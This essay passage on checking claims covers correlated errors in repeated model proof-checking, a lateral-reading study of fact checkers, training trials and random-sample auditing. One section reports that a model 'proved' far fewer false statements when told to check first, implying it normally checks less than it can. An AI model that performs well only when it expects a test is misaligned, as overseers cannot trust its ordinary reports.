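Repeating the work tests a result more directly, but it can take as much time and effort as the original. Feynman was shocked to hear of a physicist at the National Accelerator Laboratory who had to compare his measurements on heavy hydrogen with someone else's on light hydrogen, made on different apparatus. The laboratory wouldn't give him time to repeat the light hydrogen experiment because it wouldn't produce a new result. Any difference he found could have come from the apparatus.

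The repeat also needs to be independent. Kong and colleagues built a proof-checking model that reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof correct every time. On 94 proofs that the model hadn't trained on, a single reading missed the error in 23 percent of the invalid ones. If each reading had an independent 23 percent chance of missing an error, all eight would miss it less than once in 100,000 times (0.23⁸). In fact, all eight missed the error in 15 percent of the invalid proofs, because the same model tends to overlook the same errors. Asking Martin to reread his page eight times would have the same problem.

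### Leaving the page

Most readers don't have time to repeat an author's work, but they can find out who the author is. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people (ten historians with PhDs, ten professional fact checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students) think aloud as they judged live websites. They could click on anything and search the web as they normally would.

In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two American organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members, and split from the Academy in 2002 because the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article had an abstract, a list of references and a doctor's name on it, but it advised schools not to single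 out any group of pupils as being at particular risk of bullying, although gay pupils are bullied more than others.

All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians couldn't decide, and 60 percent of the students chose the College. Wineburg and McGrew gave each description of the College a score from 0 to 2, and the averages were 2.0 for the fact checkers, 0.7 for the historians and 0.16 for the students.

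The fact checkers did better mostly by reading less of the page. They left the College's opening page after 32 seconds on average and looked up the organisation elsewhere, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One left after eight seconds, read about the split on Wikipedia, and went back to the article knowing what to look for. Among the others who left, historians took 88 seconds on average and students took 100. Two historians and nine students never left.

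Seven of the ten historians mentioned the College's references as they judged the article. "I can trust this site," one said after looking at the footnotes. Most of the references were to academic journals, but several were to Yahoo News blogs and an online dictionary. Students praised the layout, the bullet points and the lack of advertisements. One thought the ".org" in the address might mean government funding.

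Another task used a minimumwage.com article arguing that raising wages in the United States would lead to higher food prices and fewer jobs. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, is behind both.

| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
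| Average score before any prompting (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Average time to find the institute | 51 seconds | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who found the firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

One fact checker glanced at the article for six seconds, found the institute's name and searched for it. She skipped the first four results and, about two minutes into the task, found a reporter's account of visiting the institute and seeing no sign of an office. Some historians tried to do the same but searched badly.

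The study is good evidence that these fact checkers were better at finding out who ran a site, but weaker evidence about whether they could judge an argument, because the scores depended mainly on identifying the organisation. Knowing who made an argument doesn't settle whether it is right, since a lobbying firm can make a sound argument about wages and a respected medical body can make a mistake. The groups were also small, and looking things up quickly is part of a fact checker's job.

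### Teaching people to read laterally

Teachers have since tried to pass on the fact checkers' method. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added lessons on it to an online college nutrition course, and students read laterally more often afterwards. Some of that improvement may have come from practice on the first test, so a trial with a comparison group is more convincing. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports such a trial across an urban school district, in which whole classes were assigned at random to have the lessons or not. Students who had the lessons became significantly better at judging online material.

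*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to evaluate sources, with 17,120 participants. Half of the courses lasted 90 minutes or less. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained student ahead of about 66 percent of untrained ones. Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects lowered the average to 0.36. Teaching lateral reading, the subject of 14 of the studies, had the largest effects.

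Results varied a lot between studies. Fendt and colleagues' 95 percent range for what another study might find runs from −0.33 to 1.17, so some courses may do nothing or make students worse. They conclude that selective publication is unlikely to have distorted the results, and several of their tests support this. But in one test, about 51 percent of the results were statistically significant, when the method estimated that only 16 percent should have been. A gap like that usually suggests that some unsuccessful results are missing.

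### Tests that fail once authors expect them

A test that a reasoner can recognize measures how well it checks when warned, which may be much better than how well it usually checks. If Martin knows that the editor alters press releases on Mondays, he can check his figures on Mondays and copy them for the rest of the week. Similarly, when Petrov and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.1 to make sure a problem was correct before solving it, the share of false statements it "proved" fell by 34.4 percentage points, so the model could evidently detect many more false statements than it normally did.

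Tests with new cases become less reliable too as the cases become known. Once the question about light on the sea is famous, students can memorise the answer along with the law. Dekoninck and colleagues have to keep replacing their questions, and each new set costs roughly $100 in model use and takes a day of human review.

Lateral reading can fail if an organisation controls what other sites say about it. One historian in Wineburg and McGrew's study searched for minimumwage.com and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added "conservative?" to the search, got more of the same, and gave up. An organisation that expected readers to look it up could pay for friendly articles on sites that seem independent.

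Independent repetition is harder to fake, because the easiest way to prepare for it is to get the work right. The same is true of proof checkers, predictions that someone else records, and audits of claims chosen at random after the author has finished. Authors can still pass these tests by luck or by copying from someone careful, but they can't pass them reliably just by making their work look careful.

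### Auditing a one-page argument

Suppose Martin writes a page arguing that the whole county should lower its speed limits because injuries in the town fell by 30 percent after it lowered its own limits. The page makes 12 checkable claims, and an editor has an hour to review it.

The argument depends on three claims, that injuries fell by 30 percent, that the new limit caused the fall, and that the rest of the county is similar to the town. The editor should check all three, since the conclusion could fail if any one is wrong.

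The best source to check is the council's casualty table, which the press release only summarizes. The table shows that injuries fell from 80 to 56, so Martin's percentage is right. But the editor also reads the earlier rows, which aren't on Martin's page. In the four years before the 80, the town had 58, 61, 55 and 59 injuries, an average of about 58, and 56 is only 4 percent below that. The town may have had one bad year, and the council may have lowered the limit because of it. Martin's percentage is therefore weak evidence that the new limit caused the fall.

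That leaves nine less important claims, such as the date of the change and the length of the road. The editor numbers them, draws three at random and finds nothing wrong. This is weak evidence that the other six are right. If two of the nine were wrong, a sample of three would miss both 42 percent of the time. The chance of missing every error would still be 12 percent if four were wrong, and about 5 percent if five were. With only nine claims, the editor might as well check the rest.

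Sampling is more useful for a long report with hundreds of claims. If a share p of them are wrong, the chance that n random claims all turn out to be right is about:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 26 percent of the report's claims were wrong, an editor who checked ten at random would still have a 5 percent chance of finding no errors. The chance would be the same with 30 claims if about 10 percent of the report's claims were wrong, and with 60 if about 5 percent were. These figures assume that the editor recognises every wrong claim. An editor who recognises only four in five would have the same chance of finding no errors in ten claims if 32 percent of the report's claims were wrong.

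The checker must also pick the claims at random. If Martin suggests which ones to check, a clean result shows only that he knows some claims that are right. Even a random sample can't reveal what he left out, such as the four earlier years, because it includes only claims he made.

A sample with no errors is better evidence that Martin's stories are accurate than that he checks them, since he could pass by copying an accurate press release. To find out whether he checks, the editor needs to look at stories where the press release was wrong.
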